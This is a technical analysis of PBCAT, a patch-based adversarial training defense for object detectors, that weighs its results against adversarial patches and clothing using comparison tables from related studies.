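Larger squares did not improve the results against clothing, and doubling the width halved the AdvTexture score. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much information about the object, or that the model lacks the capacity to learn from them. The first explanation is less convincing if they kept their usual limit on pixel changes, because much of the object would have remained visible.

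The scores also vary widely without a clear pattern. Keeping 30 percent of the sub-patches instead of half lowered the score against standard patches by 26 points, and keeping 70 percent lowered it by 15. The tables do not include the variation between training runs, so it is hard to know how much of these differences is due to chance.

### The object shows through the patch

PBCAT's formula allows patches to replace the original pixels completely, but in the experiments each pixel value changed by at most 64 levels, or 32 for FCOS and DN-DETR. With a limit of 64, two neighboring pixels at 100 and 200 can both move to 150, which erases the edge between them. An edge between black (0) and white (255) can shrink only to one between 64 and 191. The attack can therefore remove moderate contrast, but the strongest outlines keep about half their contrast or more.

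The original image always shows through this kind of training patch, so the detector can keep using it and learns to do so despite fairly strong interference. This is closer to training with stronger noise in a small area than with a sticker. Defense against Occlusion Attacks, by contrast, probably replaced the original pixels.

PBCAT nevertheless improved results against standard patches, which do hide what is behind them. A detector that responds less strongly to any local pattern, like Model C in the nine-region example, would also respond less to an opaque patch and could find the person from the rest of the body.

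The same point applies more strongly to clothing, which covers much more of the person. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a defense that caps the strength of a detector's internal features, much as Model A clips each region's contribution. Against patches of standard size, the defense raised AP50 from 37 percent to at least 53 percent. When the patches were made 1.5 times as wide and re-optimized, they did about as much damage as patches did to an undefended detector. Clothing is larger still, so such a cap alone is unlikely to account for PBCAT's results against clothing.

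### A backbone that is already robust

Before PBCAT training begins, the detector's backbone, which extracts features from the image, has already had whole-image adversarial training as an ImageNet classifier. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) introduced this approach for detectors.

A Faster R-CNN trained against whole-image noise of up to 8 levels had an AP50 under attack of 19.0 percent with an ordinary backbone and 29.0 percent with an adversarially pretrained one. When the pretrained backbone was frozen and only the rest of the detector was trained, AP50 was still 28.8 percent. The backbone thus kept most of its benefit without further training on attacked images.

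PBCAT therefore starts patch training with features that are already less sensitive to small changes. Li and colleagues consider such a backbone necessary for successful adversarial training of detectors, and left out the YOLO family because no suitable one was available. They also tested a noise-trained Faster R-CNN without such a backbone. Its scores of 54.6 percent against standard patches and 34.5 percent against AdvCaT were not far below those of the noise-only detector in the first table, but it scored only 1.4 percent against AdvTexture, compared with that detector's 30.5 percent. The two detectors were also trained against different attacks, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap.

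The patch-only detector probably started from the same robust backbone. If so, training on patches without noise seems to have undone the protection the backbone could have provided. This would explain why faint noise made such a large difference, because the noise may be needed mainly to preserve what the backbone has already learned.

### Less sensitive but worse with occlusion

A model can be less sensitive to small changes in an image and still cope poorly with covered regions. Chen, Dong and Xie measured both in the same classifiers (*Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, 2023). Whole-image adversarial training reduced the gradient of the correct class's score to about 2 percent of its ordinary size, so tiny changes to the image had far less effect. The researchers then covered the area around each classifier's most important pixels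 with plain squares. The table gives the resulting error rates. CutOut is a common technique that blanks out random squares in the training images.

| Images | Training | Black squares | Gray squares | White squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 17.6% | 8.3% | 13.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | Whole-image noise | 32.3% | 10.9% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | Noise and CutOut | 21.2% | 10.1% | 39.9% |
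| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 56.2% | 36.1% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whole-image noise | 40.5% | 18.0% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise and CutOut | 12.6% | 17.6% | 40.5% |

On ImageNet-100, noise training tripled the classifier's errors on images with white squares. The classifier relied on far fewer pixels after this training, so covering them hid most of the information it used. Duan and colleagues (2023) had reported this tendency in *Inequality Phenomenon in L∞-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*. The classifier's average confidence on correctly classified images also fell from 97 to 77 percent, so a smaller drop in confidence could cause an error. Noise training helped on the much smaller CIFAR-100 images, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because of the images' low resolution.

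The CutOut rows show a shortcut in occlusion training. On CIFAR-100, CutOut reduced the errors with black squares by more than two thirds but had almost no effect with gray or white ones. The classifier had evidently learned to handle squares of one color, presumably the one CutOut used, rather than missing information.

These classifiers had no patch training, and the squares were placed to do the most harm. But PBCAT also uses whole-image noise and a noise-trained backbone, so it could have the same weakness. Testing it with blank patches would be an easy way to find out, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

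### Transferred patches and the GAN patch

Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT with two patches optimized against the undefended Faster R-CNN. One came from T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, and the other was a naturalistic patch from Hu and colleagues' GAN method.

| Patch | Undefended AP50 | PBCAT AP50 | Points lost, undefended | Points lost, PBCAT | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
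| None | 96.2% | 95.4% | | | |
| T-SEA | 31.7% | 90.9% | 64.5 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| GAN | 54.4% | 86.3% | 41.8 | 9.1 | 0.22 |

The GAN patch was the weaker attack on the undefended detector, but it did twice as much damage to PBCAT and kept three times as large a share of its effect. One would expect this if part of PBCAT's robustness depended on how its training patches looked. That part would have to be fairly small, since even the GAN patch lost 78 percent of its effect.

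Covering could account for some of the difference. If both patches had the same size and position, PBCAT should lose about the same number of points from either one covering the person. PBCAT lost 4.5 points in total to the T-SEA patch, so covering would explain at most about half of the 9.1 points it lost to the GAN patch, unless the detector used the T-SEA patch as a sign of a person. But Li and colleagues generated each patch with its original settings, so the sizes may have differed, and without a blank patch we can't separate the loss from covering from the loss caused by the patch's pattern.

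The patches were also not re-optimized against PBCAT. How much this can matter is clear from the clothing that Zhang, Hu and colleagues optimized pixel by pixel with a smoothness penalty. They tested a Faster R-CNN that had trained only on whole-image noise, using Li, Chen and Hu's recipe:

| Clothing texture | Undefended AP50 | Noise-trained AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.5% | 93.7% |
| Optimized against the undefended detector | 0.03% | 62.7% |
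| Re-optimized against the noise-trained detector | 4.4% | 6.0% |

With the random texture as the baseline, the retained effect of the transferred clothing was 0.35. The re-optimized clothing lowered the noise-trained detector's score by 88 points, as much as the original clothing had lowered the undefended detector's. The gap was similar in footage of two people wearing printed versions of the clothes, where the transferred clothes hid the wearer from the noise-trained detector in 5 percent of the images and the re-optimized clothes did so in 77 percent.

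PBCAT's physical test used four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothing. The detector found the people in most frames, but the clothes weren't designed to fool PBCAT, so the videos are weak evidence. The re-optimized digital clothing is a much better test, although AdvTexture still has to repeat its pattern and AdvCaT still has to look like camouflage. The noise-only detector scored 30.5 and 39.6 percent against these two attacks but only 6.0 percent against the freer pixel-by-pixel clothing. PBCAT's 60.2 and 56.4 percent against the same two attacks may therefore also overstate its robustness to clothing in general.

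There is no sign that PBCAT simply obstructs the attacker's gradients. Li and colleagues trained three different detectors with it and tested each on standard patches optimized against all three. Each detector's own patch did more damage than the other two. For FCOS, AP50 was 58.0 percent with its own patch and 79 to 80 percent with the others.

### Combining noise training with a texture cue

No one seems to have independently replicated PBCAT, but a 2026 study by Zhang, Chang and colleagues, from the same research group, helps to interpret its results. They took the noise-trained Faster R-CNN and, without any patch training, added a step that blurs any region with unusually high contrast at one of several scales. Their scores for noise training alone were within 2 points of those in the PBCAT study, so the two studies' results should be roughly comparable.

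| Defense | Standard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise only | 55.5% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Noise and contrast blurring | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The blurring step uses an explicit texture cue, as Model B does, yet the combination did better than PBCAT on two of the three attacks and nearly as well on the third. An attacker can avoid the blurring by keeping every pixel of the patch close to gray. This low-contrast attack reduced the detector's AP50 to 58.8 percent with ordinary training, but only to 92.7 percent with noise training. Patches faint enough to avoid the blurring were too faint to mislead the noise-trained detector, which is less sensitive.

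Noise training also makes the detector less sensitive, so the attacker has to use a stronger pattern to fool it, and the stronger pattern is easier to recognize. Zhang, Chang and colleagues found that standard patches optimized against the noise-trained detector had more contrast than ordinary photographs at all six scales they measured, not just the five finest.

A texture cue is therefore a weakness only if patches without that texture can still do harm. A PBCAT detector could have learned a similar combination, giving less weight to strong patterns and withstanding weak ones. That would fit its good results against re-optimized patches and the fact that the GAN patch retains more of its effect, but no experiment has tested for such a mechanism inside the detector.

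Camouflage is a harder case for this kind of defense because its few colors limit the contrast. AdvCaT was the most effective of the three attacks against both PBCAT and the blurring defense. In *AdvTiles*, a more recent camouflage attack, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) assembled a pattern from small, individually optimized tiles and reported an average success rate of 86.2 percent across several person detectors.
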